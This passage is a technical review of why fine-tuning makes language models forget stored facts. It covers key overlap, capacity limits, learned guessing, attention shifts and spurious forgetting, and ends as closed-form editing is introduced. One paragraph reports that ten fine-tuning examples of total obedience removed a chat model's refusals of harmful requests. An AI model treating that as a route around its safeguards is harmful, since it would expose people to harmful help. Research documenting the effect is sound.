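Three explanations for why fine-tuning damages old facts predict different patterns of damage. If the cause is overlap between keys, the damage should depend on how closely the new facts resemble the old ones. If the model's memory is full, it can store something new only by losing something old, so the damage should depend on how much the model learns and should spread widely. If the cause is a habit of guessing, fine-tuning on unknown facts rewards the model for answering questions whose answers it hasn't stored, and it may then start to guess even when it has stored the answer. In that case any unknown facts should do harm, whatever names appear in them.

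### Invented place names

Kaplan and colleagues tested these predictions by training the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer "Which country is X located in?" for between 1,000 and a million invented places. They made some names resemble real ones, such as Bergadena, by cutting real place names into tokens and recombining the pieces, and discarded any result that was a real place. The other names were random identifiers such as Loc_fcfb46ee. They assigned each place a real country at random, with all countries about equally common.

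The model learned all the new facts in every condition. Accuracy on held-out old facts fell 39 points from its peak with a million name-like places, but only 0 to 4 points with identifiers, however many there were. The type of answer hardly mattered. When Kaplan and colleagues replaced the real countries with invented country names or random labels, accuracy still fell 38 to 41 points with a million name-like places and about 4 points with a million identifiers.

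A full memory doesn't easily explain this contrast, because the model stored the same number of facts in both cases. Nor does a general habit of guessing, because the model got the same practice at answering questions whose answers it couldn't have known.

Kaplan and colleagues then made two intermediate kinds of name by replacing one or two tokens of a name-like key with pieces of identifiers. They trained the model on 10,000 places with each kind of name. Before any fine-tuning, they had measured how similar the model's internal representations of the new names were to those of real cities.

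| New names | Mean cosine similarity to real cities (last layer) | Points lost on old facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Name-like, two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Name-like, one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 |

Forgetting rose with similarity at every step, and the ranking by similarity was the same at every layer except the earliest. This is the best evidence so far that overlap between facts affects forgetting in a pretrained model.

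But this doesn't rule out every kind of guessing. Names that are closer to real cities in the model's representations are also more likely to be classified as cities. A simple classifier trained on those representations gave identifiers a 29% probability of being a city and name-like keys 71%, with the other two kinds in between. A model that had learned to guess only for city-like names would therefore lose old facts in the same order.

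### A million identifiers against ten thousand names

The forgetting law ranks conditions by accumulated overlap, $S$, which is the number of new facts times their mean squared overlap with the old fact. At 10,000 facts, it ranks the four kinds of name correctly. It should also rank conditions that differ in both the number of new facts and their similarity to the old one. The square of the mean cosine is a lower bound on the mean squared overlap, so we can use it to estimate a lower bound on $S$.

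| New facts | Least possible $S$ | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 identifiers | 2,000 | 2.1 |
| 10,000 name-like places | 5,000 | 10.3 |
| 1,000,000 identifiers | 200,000 | about 4 |
| 1,000,000 name-like places | 500,000 | 39 |

A cosine can't exceed 1, so $S$ for the 10,000 name-like places is at most 10,000. A million identifiers therefore have at least 20 times as much accumulated overlap and should cause more forgetting under the law, but they caused less than half as much. Making the names more similar increased $S$ about 2.5 times and raised the loss from 2.1 points to 10.3, while adding identifiers increased $S$ a hundredfold and raised the loss only to about 4.

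Kaplan and colleagues use the law only for rankings, but the problem remains, because finding out which condition causes more forgetting means ranking the conditions.

The last layer may be the wrong place to measure overlap. The law would rank these two conditions correctly if the typical overlap between identifiers were less than a tenth of the overlap between name-like keys at the point where the model looks up its facts. The published averages at the last layer are far from that ratio.

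A more interesting repair, which remains a conjecture, is that much of each cosine comes from a component that all the keys share. $S$ gives only an upper limit on the variance of the damage. The exact expression also depends on how the corrections for different facts combine, and some of them can cancel. Let $e_j = v_j - \bar v_j$ be the correction for new fact $j$, $\rho_j$ its overlap with an old fact, and $\bar\rho$ the average of these overlaps. The total change at the old key is then proportional to

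$$\sum_j e_j\,\rho_j = \bar\rho \sum_j e_j + \sum_j e_j\,(\rho_j - \bar\rho)$$

The first term on the right vanishes once the model's average prediction matches the overall mix of new answers. A model can learn that mix early because it doesn't need to tell the new places apart. After that, the damage depends on how much the overlaps vary, regardless of their average. A real city might overlap almost equally with every identifier, because identifiers differ only in a few random characters. The city's overlap with name-like places presumably varies more, since some of them share a token with it.

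An experiment by Palit and colleagues gives this idea some support. In a small network, they removed the part of every first-layer update that lay along the direction shared by all keys. The early collapse disappeared, and the network still learned the new facts. But after 5,000 steps its accuracy on the old facts was 0.45, no better than the 0.51 it reached without the change. The lasting loss therefore came from the part of the updates specific to individual facts, and the shared part caused a temporary loss.

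If the conjecture is right, the law needs a different measure of overlap. The four average cosines would then explain the ranking at 10,000 facts only if the spread of the overlaps rose along with their average. Measuring that spread, or recomputing the cosines after subtracting the average key, would test this directly.

The keys could also move apart during training. In the run with 10,000 name-like places, the cosine similarity between real and invented places fell by about 0.09. Identifiers may be even easier to separate from real cities because they all begin with "Loc_". If so, the overlap measured before training would overstate the interference during most of training.

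### When a memory has no room left

Any store with a finite number of weights has a limit. For a linear memory with random keys, in which every fact has its own answer, Giorlandino and colleagues calculated where the limit lies, and Barnfield and colleagues have since proved it. When the memory is large, the greatest number of facts $p$ that a matrix with $d$ rows and $d$ columns can hold satisfies

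$$p \log p = \tfrac{1}{2}\,d^2$$

For 1,000 dimensions, the limit is about 46,000 facts. Picking one answer out of 46,000 takes 15.5 bits, so the memory holds about 0.7 bits per weight. Beyond the limit, no matrix returns every fact correctly, however it was trained. Nichani and colleagues proved that the capacity of two-layer networks also grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights. For modern transformers, Marek and colleagues give a typical capacity of 2 to 4 bits per parameter.

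Training on everything together fails if the memory is full, but it can prevent ordinary interference. McCloskey and Cohen's network, for example, lost its first list only when it learned the two lists one after the other.

Marek and colleagues showed this with a transformer of 6 million parameters. They trained it on mixtures of English and Spanish text until it stopped improving, and no mixture gave a low loss on both languages. They then compared two models of this size that had first been trained on English. One was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, a common ratio for getting the most out of a given amount of computation. The other was trained on 17,000 tokens per parameter, or about 100 billion tokens.

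They fine-tuned both models on Spanish, penalizing each for changing its predictions on text it had generated. The lightly trained model improved at Spanish without getting worse at English. The heavily trained model could improve at Spanish only by getting worse at English, and the strength of the penalty determined the balance between the two.

Further runs varied training length and model size. With a weak penalty, every model reached the target for Spanish but forgot a lot of English. With a strong penalty, small or heavily trained models failed to reach the target even after 100 passes through the data. Among models with the same loss on English, larger ones forgot less.

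These experiments make a good case that a model can run out of capacity. However, Marek and colleagues inferred spare capacity from size and training loss rather than measuring how much information each model held. Long training may also make a model's weights more sensitive to change, which would increase forgetting even in a model with spare capacity. There is also much more to learn in a language than in a list of facts.

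Full memories may be common in practice, since developers train some small models on up to 60,000 tokens per parameter. But a lack of room can't explain the 39-point loss in the experiment with invented places. Specifying one of about 200 countries takes 7.6 bits, so a million new facts need about 7.6 million bits. At 2 bits per parameter, the Qwen model can hold 3 billion bits. If it was completely full and lost one old bit for every new one, it would lose about 0.25% of what it had stored. That could cause a 39-point loss on real places only if almost all the lost bits came from facts similar to the new ones, in which case overlap would determine which facts the model lost.

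### Learning to answer without knowing

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made the argument about guessing widely known in a 2023 talk. According to the AI news site The Decoder, he compared a pretrained model to a graph of facts, and fine-tuning to learning a function that reads answers out of it. Suppose the training data include the question "What is the genre of Star Wars?" with the answer "Sci-Fi". If that fact is already in the graph, the model learns to read answers out of the graph. But if the data also include a question about the name of the Han Solo spin-off film, and that fact isn't in the graph, the model learns to answer even when the graph doesn't contain the answer.

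Goldberg (2023) argues in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* that training a model on an answer it hasn't learned can have two effects. The model may memorise that answer, which does no harm but teaches it little about other questions. Or it may learn a general lesson, and the only one available is to make up a plausible answer. The people who write the training data can't easily avoid this, because they don't know which facts the model has already learned.

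Readers objected in the comments under Goldberg's essay. One argued that the reasoning works if fine-tuning changes only the last few layers and leaves the stored facts alone, but that if it changes every weight, the model can store the new fact as it does in pretraining. Another pointed to OpenAI's results for InstructGPT, in which models fine-tuned on human-written answers made things up less often than the original models.

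Schulman's argument also doesn't clearly explain the loss of old facts. A model that has learned to make up answers should do so when it lacks the fact, which would explain false answers to questions it could never answer correctly. But it isn't obvious why it would guess when asked about a fact it has stored.

### Ignoring the subject's name

Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024), in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, proposed a mechanism that fills this gap. Their theory uses a one-layer transformer that reads two tokens, a subject $s$ and a token $r$ that marks the type of question, such as "occupation". The model's output is a weighted average of what it associates with each:

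$$\alpha\, W_V\,\phi(s) + (1-\alpha)\, W_V\,\phi(r)$$

Here $\phi$ turns a token into a vector, $W_V$ is the matrix that stores the facts, and $\alpha$ is the share of attention on the subject. The question type alone suggests a generic answer, such as "actor". Ghosal and colleagues define a fact's salience as the score the correct answer gets from the subject alone.

Suppose the question type gives "actor" a score of 2. If a well-known chemist's occupation has a salience of 4, the model answers correctly when $4\alpha > 2(1-\alpha)$, so more than a third of the attention has to go to the name. For an obscure chemist with a salience of 1, the name needs more than two-thirds. If attention to names falls from 0.7 to 0.5, the model still answers correctly about the first chemist but answers "actor" for the second, even though $W_V$ hasn't changed and still holds both facts.

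Fine-tuning moves attention towards whichever token does more to raise the probability of the correct answer. Ghosal and colleagues showed that the update to the attention weights is proportional to

$$(s_{rel} - r_{rel})\,\big(\phi(s) - \phi(r)\big)\,\phi(r)^\top$$

where $s_{rel}$ and $r_{rel}$ measure how much each token helps. For a well-known fact the name helps more, so attention moves towards it. For a little-known fact the question type may help more, and attention then moves away from the name. The question type is the same for every subject, so the model also pays less attention to the names in all other questions of that type.

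They tested the prediction on Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, using questions about countries, sports and occupations from PopQA. To keep the answers constant, they trained only on questions with the most common answer of each type: USA, soccer and actor. They split these questions by whether the subject was popular or obscure, trained a separate model on each set, and tested both models on questions with other answers. The model trained on popular subjects answered 44.5% correctly, compared with 37.4% for the model trained on obscure ones. The second model's attention to subjects' names was also weaker, consistent with the theory.

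The gap was widest for less popular test questions, so the first model's advantage didn't come from a closer match between its training and test questions. On history questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, Mistral 7B scored 68.7% after training on the most familiar half of the questions, 59.4% after training on the least familiar half and 67.4% after training on the full set. On the open-ended datasets, training on a random half of the questions worked nearly as well as training on the most popular half, so a moderate number of well-known facts seems to offset much of the harm from training on lesser-known ones.

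The main experiment is limited evidence about lost facts for two reasons. First, always answering "USA", "soccer" or "actor" was correct throughout training, so a model could fit the data perfectly without reading the names. That shortcut would often be wrong in ordinary training data, where answers vary. Second, the original model got only 20.1% of the test questions right when asked without examples, so both kinds of training improved it. The experiment shows that training on little-known facts improved recall less than training on well-known ones, but not that it lowered the model's accuracy below its starting level.

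### Does a change in attention explain the lost facts?

The experiment with invented places is a difficult test for this mechanism. All the questions had the same wording, and the model couldn't have known anything about the identifiers, so their names offered little help at first. According to the one-layer theory, training on them should reduce attention to the subject in every question about a location, but training on a million identifiers did very little damage.

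The shift in attention may be temporary. To give the right country for each of a million identifiers, the model has to attend closely to them, so later training should move attention back to the names. If so, the shift can't explain the losses that remain after a model has learned its new facts. It better explains losses when training stops early. In the 2024 experiment by Gekhman and colleagues, a model trained only on unknown facts already scored 7 points lower on the maybe-known questions at its best stopping point than one trained on highly known facts.

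Kaplan and colleagues also ran a relevant test, though they designed it for another purpose. They fine-tuned the small Qwen model on equal numbers of known and unknown facts, but updated only some of its weights.

| Weights that training could change | New facts learned | Accuracy on held-out old facts |
|---|---|---|
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
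| All | 94.6% | 78.0% |

When only the attention layers could change, the model could still learn to ignore names, and training rewarded it just as much for answering questions beyond its knowledge. Yet it kept nearly all the old facts. When the attention weights were fixed instead, it lost as many old facts as in ordinary fine-tuning. So forgetting accompanied the storage of new facts, at least in this model. In larger models, training all the attention weights did cause forgetting, which the paper attributes to the new facts those weights could store.

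Freezing the attention weights doesn't fully determine where a model attends, because that also depends on the representations passed up from the feed-forward layers. Studies that measured attention directly have found different results. Zucchet and colleagues saw attention patterns barely change while their small transformer's recall collapsed. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), which used biographies of invented people, reports that learning new facts changed how much attention went to people's names. Adding a few known facts late in training restored the attention and reduced the errors, but it may have repaired other things too, so it doesn't prove that attention was the cause. The errors also spread mainly between questions with similar wording, which is consistent with both overlap between facts and a change in attention.

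### One factor per old example, one per new task

If overlap between individual facts decides what a model forgets, training on different data should damage different facts. Jin and Ren (2024) measured how far this is true in *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations*. They fine-tuned a separate copy of an OLMo model, whose original training data are public, on each of 85 tasks. They then recorded how much each copy's loss had risen on each of about 140,000 documents from the original data.

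They asked how closely a simple product could reproduce these results:

$$z_{ij} \approx \alpha_i\,\beta_j$$

Here $z_{ij}$ is the damage that task $i$ does to document $j$, and $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_j$ are numbers for the task and the document. If the formula held exactly, some tasks would do more damage than others, but the same documents would always be damaged most. The formula accounted for more than half of the variation in damage, and adding two more products of the same form raised this to at least 69%. The pattern was simpler in the older Pythia and MPT models, where three products explained over 88% of the variation, than in the newer OLMo 2, where they explained about 65%.

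Jin and Ren also, however, compared each task with each document by their wording, by the model's representations of them and by their gradients, and none of these measures of similarity had a correlation above 0.1 with the damage. The gradient result counts most against the overlap account, because the theory for deep networks uses a similar comparison in place of key overlap.

A product of two factors could still come from overlapping keys. If every key contains a different amount of one shared component, the overlap between a new key and an old one is roughly the product of those two amounts. Margins would have a similar effect, since any task could make the model forget a document it barely remembers. Each task also contains many examples, so their individual overlaps with a document may average out. Jin and Ren also measured the loss on long passages of text, and most of that loss depends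 more on grammar and style than on single facts. Their results therefore don't contradict the experiment with invented places, but they suggest that overlap is a poor predictor of which documents the model will forget during ordinary fine-tuning.

Kaplan and colleagues showed that name-like places do more damage on average than identifiers, but in Jin and Ren's terms, this could simply mean that one set of training data has a larger $\alpha$. The evidence for overlap is missing a test of the more specific prediction that old facts involving Milan or Kyoto are damaged most by new names that resemble that particular city's name. Such a test would require comparing individual old facts across several sets of new names.

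### How the causes can combine

The forgetting law can account for all three causes. A linear memory near its limit has small margins, so the same interference changes more answers than it would in a memory with plenty of room. This would explain why Marek and colleagues' heavily trained models forgot more, even though the new text was the same.

Ignoring a subject's name increases overlap. In the one-layer model of Ghosal and colleagues, the vector that the model passes on is a mixture of the name and the question type. Two questions of the same type about different people have no overlap in their names, but they share the question type, so the cosine similarity of their mixtures is

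$$\frac{(1-\alpha)^2}{\alpha^2 + (1-\alpha)^2}$$

The overlap between two facts of the same type is 0.16 when 70% of attention is on the name, and 0.50 when 50% is. A model that has begun to put less attention on names would therefore also have more interference whenever a later layer stores a new fact of that type.

The habit of guessing can also be seen as interference in a different matrix, the attention weights. The update to these weights is an outer product whose key is the question type. All questions of one type share the same key, so what the model learns from one little-known fact carries over in full to the others.

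The main cause probably depends on the model and the data. For a pretrained model that learns up to a million facts about plausible-sounding places, the evidence favours overlap, although the current law doesn't explain how the damage changes with scale. A full memory should matter most for small models after very long training. A model is most likely to ignore names and guess when training is short, the subjects are obscure and a few generic answers are usually correct.

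The causes also differ in whether the old facts remain in the weights. A model that merely ignores names still has them, and a few well-known examples may be enough to bring them back. If the memory is full, some old facts must be lost to store new ones. Overlapping writes could erase an old fact, or could leave it in the weights but push the correct answer just below a rival.

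## Are the old facts erased or only out of reach?

A wrong answer about an old fact doesn't show whether the fact has left the weights. The model may have lost whatever distinguished the right answer, or it may still have it but score another answer slightly higher. Tulving and Pearlstone (1966) drew a similar distinction for human memory in *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words*. Available information is still in memory, while accessible information is what a person can retrieve at that moment. They played lists of words to 929 high-school students and asked them to write down what they remembered. About half of the students got the words' categories as cues, such as "weapons" or "professions". On a list of 48 words from 48 categories, students remembered about 16 words without cues and about 36 with them. All the students had heard the list under the same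 conditions, so those without cues must have had many more words in memory than they could retrieve. Lucky guesses could explain only a small part of the difference.

### Relearning as a test

Hetherington and Seidenberg (1989), in *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?*, applied a similar test to McCloskey and Cohen's arithmetic network. After training on sums with a one and then on sums with a two, the network got only 12.5% of the ones sums right. They then trained it on the ones sums again, together with sums with a three, which were new to it. It got 86.3% of the ones sums right after three passes and 97.5% after five.

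The speed of this recovery proves little by itself, because the network did about as well on the threes during those five passes. But over the first 25 passes, it made significantly fewer errors on the ones than on the threes. The two sets were equally hard for a network that learned both from scratch, so this advantage, which psychologists call savings, must have come from the earlier training.

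Savings, or faster relearning, show that the weights kept some trace of the old sums, but not how much, because the network was retrained on the same sums it was tested on. A stricter test retrains a network on some of the old facts and measures its recall of the ones left out.

### Spurious forgetting

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) ran this stricter test in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*. They trained a transformer from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people and then on questions about them, until it answered nearly all correctly. Next they trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Accuracy on the old questions fell to about 10% within 150 steps.

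At many points during training, Zheng and colleagues copied the model, trained the copy for one pass on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. The answers in one half did not help with those in the other, so a model that had lost the facts should have scored close to zero. Copies made during the first 150 steps, when the model's accuracy without this extra training was collapsing, scored nearly 100%, and those made at the end scored 96%. They named this spurious forgetting, a drop in performance that can be reversed by training on data that contain none of the lost facts.

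Half of the old questions is a lot of data. The paper's more striking result required only ten examples, but it concerns behaviour, not facts. After training on ten examples of total obedience, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model went from refusing every harmful request in a test set to refusing none. Training it on ten refusals brought the refusal rate back to about 99%.

Zheng and colleagues attribute the losses to a decline in "task alignment", a model's ability to apply what it knows to a particular task. This explanation doesn't fit the biographies very well, because the old and new questions had the same format.

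### A small model that forgets and remembers

Palit and colleagues studied a case in which recall returns without any old examples. During fine-tuning on new facts alone, recall of some old facts collapses, partly recovers and then slowly declines. They reproduced this sequence in a network simple enough to analyse. Each fact has the key

$$k_i = \sqrt{\alpha}\,\mu + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,e_i$$

where $\mu$ is a direction that all keys share, $e_i$ is a random direction specific to the fact, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the shared part. Any two such keys overlap by about $\alpha$. The network has two weight matrices with a normalisation step between them:

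$$h_i = W_1 k_i, \qquad p_i = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(W_2\,\sqrt{d}\,\frac{h_i}{\lVert h_i\rVert}\right)$$

Normalisation gives every hidden state $h_i$ the same length, $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions.

In the standard version, $d$ is 128, $\alpha$ is 0.5 and there are 32 possible answers, divided into two halves. The network first learns two groups of 128 old facts, with group A's answers all in one half and group B's all in the other. It then trains on 128 new facts, whose answers all come from group B's half. Recall of group A falls to 17% and later recovers to a little over 50%.

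### Why recall collapses

Training on a new fact changes $W_1$, which moves the hidden states of old facts too. For an old fact $a$ and $n$ new facts, the rate of movement is

$$\dot h_a = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{b}(k_b^\top k_a)\,\delta_b \;\approx\; -\alpha\,\bar\delta$$

Here $\delta_b$ is the gradient of new fact $b$'s loss with respect to its hidden state, and $\bar\delta$ is the average of these gradients. The approximation replaces every key overlap with $\alpha$. The resulting change in hidden state is the same for every old fact, and this is the common shift.

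Early in fine-tuning, the gradients partly add up instead of cancelling, so the shift isn't small. The network has learned answers from both halves, so it spreads its predictions for the new keys over both, but the right answers are all in group B's half. Each gradient therefore includes a push towards that half, whatever the individual answer is.

The old facts can collapse before the network has learned the new ones because all the new facts share this push. The average gradient moves every hidden state with a weight of 0.5, while a new fact's own gradient moves its hidden state with a weight of only $1/n$, or 1/128 here.

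The collapse leaves most of the information about group A in place. Suppose the right answer to one of its facts scores 5, the highest-scoring wrong answer in the same half scores 2, and the highest-scoring answer in the other half scores 3. If the shift adds 4 to every score in the other half, that last answer rises to 7 and the network gives it instead of the right one. But the right answer still scores 3 more than any other answer in its own half, and subtracting 4 from the other half's scores makes it the network's answer again.

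Palit and colleagues found this pattern at the lowest point of the collapse. The right answer ranked first overall for only 17% of group A's facts, but it ranked first within its own half for 93%, where guessing would give about 6%. Normalisation makes the collapse worse because the part of each hidden state that identifies the fact shrinks by about a third as the shift grows. Group B escapes the collapse because the shift favours the half that contains its answers.

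### Why the shift reverses

Normalisation also causes the recovery. Let $s$ be the length of the common shift, measured as the distance that group A's average hidden state has moved since fine-tuning began. If we assume very small training steps and treat all new facts as having equally large shared and individual parts, $s$ changes at the rate

$$\dot s = \alpha\sqrt d\;\frac{\sigma\,(\sigma\,\bar\gamma_{sh} - s\,\bar\gamma_{ind})}{(s^2+\sigma^2)^{3/2}}$$

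Here $\sigma$ is the length of a new fact's individual part, which is the part of its hidden state at right angles to the shift. The two $\gamma$ terms are averages over the new facts:

- $\bar\gamma_{sh}$, the shared margin, measures how much the shift's direction favours the right answer over the network's current average prediction.
- $\bar\gamma_{ind}$, the individual margin, measures the same thing for the individual parts.

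Everything outside the brackets is positive, so the sign of the expression in brackets determines whether the shift grows or shrinks. The first term, $\sigma\bar\gamma_{sh}$, is the benefit of moving further in the shared direction. The second, $-s\bar\gamma_{ind}$, comes from normalisation, which fixes the total length, so a longer shift makes the individual parts shorter. Shortening them lowers the loss on the new facts while they push the output towards wrong answers, and raises it once they push towards the right ones.

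Initially $s$ is zero, so only the shared margin can start the shift. This margin soon falls close to zero, because the shared direction can move probability into the correct half but can't distinguish between the answers within it. By then the individual margin is driving the shift. It is negative at first, because the network assigns high probability to wrong answers for the new facts, so the shift keeps growing.

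Suppose $\sigma = 1$, $s = 2$ and the shared margin is 0.1. With an individual margin of −1, the expression in brackets is $0.1 + 2 = 2.1$, and the shift grows. Once the network has learned the new facts and the individual margin is +1, the expression is $0.1 - 2 = -1.9$, and the shift shrinks. If the margins stayed at 0.1 and +1, the shift would settle at $s = 0.1$.

The shift never disappears completely, because the pull weakens as the margins and the errors on the new facts shrink towards zero together. $W_2$ also keeps some of its bias towards the new answers. When Palit and colleagues froze $W_2$ during fine-tuning, recall of group A recovered to 61% instead of 56%.

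A fuller version of the equation, with separate values for each new fact, tracked the common part of the hidden states in the simulation to within 1% of its range. This is a strong check on how the shift depends on the margins. But the calculation used margins measured during training, so the equation does not predict the whole course of training from the starting weights.

### Why erosion lasts

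Key overlaps are only approximately equal to $\alpha$. The small differences between them move each old fact in a direction of its own. When the keys have many dimensions, the typical size of this movement is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-\alpha}{d}}\;\lVert \Delta W_\perp\rVert$$

where $\lVert\Delta W_\perp\rVert$ is the overall size of the change in $W_1$, leaving out the part that acts on $\mu$. In the standard network, each old fact moves by about one-sixteenth of that size.

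These movements are small during the collapse, but no term in the equations reverses them. They accumulate for as long as the new facts produce errors, and this causes erosion. They also depend on key overlap. When the network got a fact in group A wrong, it gave the answer belonging to the new fact with the most similar key twice as often as the answer belonging to a randomly chosen new fact.

To separate the two kinds of loss, Palit and colleagues took copies of the network during fine-tuning and removed the part of the change in $W_1$ that acts on $\mu$. When group A's recall was at its lowest, this raised it from 17% to 100%. After about 1,000 steps, it raised recall only from 55% to 91%, so by then some of the loss came from changes specific to individual facts. Group B's recall also fell steadily, but removing the same part of the change hardly helped, because group B's answers compete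 directly with the new ones.

The same split explains why practising some old facts can bring back others. When the researchers included 16 of the 128 facts from group A in every training batch, recall of the other 112 fell no lower than 50%, compared with 17% without practice. Practising the 16 facts countered a shift that affected the whole group. But it raised recall at the end of training only from 54% to 62%, because practising one fact does little to reverse the changes specific to another.

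### Removing one ingredient at a time

The full sequence of collapse, recovery and erosion needs three ingredients: keys with a shared part, new answers from one half and normalisation.

| Change to the network | What happens to group A |
|---|---|
| None | Recall collapses, partly recovers and then erodes |
| Weaker shared part (smaller $\alpha$) | The collapse slows down, and with no shared part only gradual forgetting remains |
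| New answers from both halves | Recall declines gradually |
| No normalisation, or a step that replaces negative numbers with zero | Recall collapses and doesn't return |

When the new answers came from both halves, the old hidden states still moved together and nearly as far, but the push towards the half without group A's answers was ten times weaker. A large shared movement therefore does little harm unless it favours the wrong answers.

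Without normalisation, the equation for the shift reduces to $\dot s = \alpha\bar\gamma_{sh}$. The individual margin no longer appears in it, so learning the new facts cannot reverse the shift.

### The same pattern in a transformer

The transformer that Palit and colleagues trained on biographies meets the same conditions. It contains normalisation layers, its questions follow common templates, and the researchers divided the possible answers to each question into two pools. The new people's answers came from only one pool. When recall of old facts with answers in the other pool had fallen to 12%, the right answer still ranked first within that pool for 86% of those facts. Each pool contained about 60 to 110 answers, so guessing would pick the right one less than 2% of the time.

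For each type of fact, the researchers then averaged the change in scores over all the old facts and subtracted this average from each fact's scores. This removed the collapse and left only a slow decline. In a version with feed-forward layers, the subtraction raised recall from 53% to 99%. This is good evidence that the facts were still there, but it isn't a practical repair, because it requires knowing how the old facts' scores have changed.

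The change shared across facts didn't cause the full collapse alone. It left the right answers ranked only slightly above wrong ones, and smaller changes specific to each fact pushed many of them below a wrong answer. This was especially clear in the version with feed-forward layers. An old fact can therefore become inaccessible through the two kinds of change together and return when only one of them is reversed.

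The theory predicts that the recovery depends on learning the new facts, not on the number of training steps. Changing the learning rate and batch size moved the lowest point from step 34 to step 100, but at each lowest point the model knew between 36% and 44% of the new facts. With 125 new people instead of 500, the model knew 89% of the new facts when the old ones began to return, so this range isn't a universal threshold. In the small network, by contrast, the shift always peaked when the individual margin became positive, however many new facts there were. Higher learning rates also made the collapse deeper, which the equation for the shift doesn't explain.

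### A pretrained model with two kinds of new facts

The strongest test used OLMo 2 1B, an open language model with about a billion parameters. Palit and colleagues measured its recall of 422 real facts, such as who manufactures a product, and it got 87% right before fine-tuning. They then fine-tuned it in separate runs on two kinds of new facts, with no old facts in the training data. No new answer began with the same token as any old answer.

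One set described 250 invented people, with employers, birth cities, citizenships and languages assigned at random. The other had 1,415 facts about real products whose manufacturers the model didn't know. A person's name gave no clue to the employer, but a product often gave a clue to its maker, since a car model probably comes from a carmaker.

In both runs, recall of the old facts first rose to about 93%, then fell. Recall rose because fine-tuning made the model more likely to continue the sentence with an answer rather than something else. This corrected its responses to some questions where it already gave the right answer a higher probability than other answers. With the invented people, recall dropped to 28% at step 80, when the model had learned only 3% of the new facts, and later partly recovered. With the real products, it never recovered and kept falling even after the model had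 learned every new fact.

The theory attributes the difference to the shared margin. Once the model is choosing among the right kind of answers, a common shift can't help it match random employers to invented names. But the features that similar products share still help predict their manufacturers, so training tends to preserve the shift. By this account, the regularities that help a model learn new facts quickly can also keep old ones out of reach.

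### Removing one direction from each update

In the small network, the common shift comes from a single outer product in the change to $W_1$. In a large model, such an outer product should initially dominate the change to each weight matrix. Singular value decomposition splits each change into outer products ordered by size. Palit and colleagues removed the largest one from the change to each of 112 matrices in OLMo. As a control, they removed a random outer product of the same size. They tested the edited copies and continued training from the unedited weights.

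| New facts | Step | Old facts recalled: as trained | Largest direction removed | Random direction removed | New facts recalled: as trained | Largest direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28% | 77% | 28% | 3% | 1% |
| Invented people | 400 | 38% | 70% | 38% | 90% | 40% |
| Real products | 80 | 73% | 88% | 73% | 46% | 25% |
| Real products | 400 | 55% | 79% | 55% | 100% | 66% |

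Removing a random direction as a control made no difference, so the gain depends on which direction is removed, not just on making the weight change smaller. The largest direction accounted for only about 15% of the squared size of a typical change, yet removing it restored most of what the model had lost about the old facts. Much of that knowledge was still in the weights even in the run with real products, where continued training never brought the old facts back.

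After 400 steps, removing the largest direction lowered recall of the new facts from 90% to 40% for the invented people and from 100% to 66% for the products. The edit might therefore simply undo some of the fine-tuning. To test this, the researchers compared edited models with earlier, unedited ones that knew the same share of the new facts about products. When both models recalled 34% of the new facts, the edited one recalled 88% of the old facts and the unedited one 73%. When both recalled 66% of the new facts, they recalled 79% and 72% of the old ones. In these comparisons, the edit preserved more old facts than stopping early did, but it loses too many new facts for a developer who needs them all.

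The table also shows that after 400 steps of training on the invented people, recall of the old facts had naturally recovered only 10 points from its lowest level and was still 49 points below where it started. Removing one direction per matrix brought back another 32 points. That one direction may not capture the whole shift, and different prompts or brief retraining might recover more, so the remaining gap doesn't measure how much the model has erased.

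### Does it matter what the new answers are?

Palit and colleagues varied a different property of the new answers than Kaplan and colleagues did, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. Kaplan and colleagues replaced the real countries assigned to invented places with other labels and found that the type of new answer hardly affected forgetting. Palit and colleagues changed whether the new answers came from the same pool as those of the old facts they were testing, and this decided whether recall collapsed or declined slowly.

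The studies also measured forgetting differently. Kaplan and colleagues reported the drop from peak accuracy in runs where the model learned every new fact, so this number may not reflect a temporary collapse that had already reversed. Their training data also included facts the model already knew, which could have counteracted a common shift, as the practised facts did in the small network.

In their forgetting law, the bias fades as the model learns the new facts, much like the common shift, while the fluctuation builds up like erosion. The two accounts may therefore describe different stages of the same process. Researchers could check this by repeating the experiment with random labels, leaving out the known facts and testing the old ones every few steps. If both accounts are right, random labels should cause a deeper early collapse than real countries but a similar loss at the end. Kaplan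 and colleagues also accept that some of the errors they observed may reflect worse recall of facts the model still holds.

### Limits of the explanation

Palit and colleagues describe their small network as deliberately extreme, and they expect normalisation to produce a weaker recovery on real data. Their evidence from pretrained models comes from one model with a billion parameters. Besides differing in how predictable the answers were, one set of new facts covered four attributes of people and the other covered one attribute of products, so the experiment doesn't isolate why only one run recovered. A cleaner comparison would keep the same products and shuffle their manufacturers.

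The theory also doesn't fully explain the experiment that gave spurious forgetting its name. Zheng and colleagues drew the answers for old and new people from the same pools. Palit and colleagues saw only a slow decline under that condition, but in Zheng's experiment recall collapsed within 150 steps, and almost all of it could be recovered. Something other than a shift towards a separate set of answers must have put those facts out of reach, and neither paper identifies it.

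## How does closed-form editing protect the facts already stored?

In fine-tuning, each gradient step moves the weights along the new keys, regardless of which facts are already stored. A closed-form edit uses the old keys to calculate a direction that disturbs those facts less, then makes the whole change in one step. The best-known method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), comes from the 2022 paper in which Meng and colleagues traced factual recall in GPT-2 XL. ROME changes one matrix, the $W_2$ of a single middle feed-forward layer.

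### Deriving the rank-one edit

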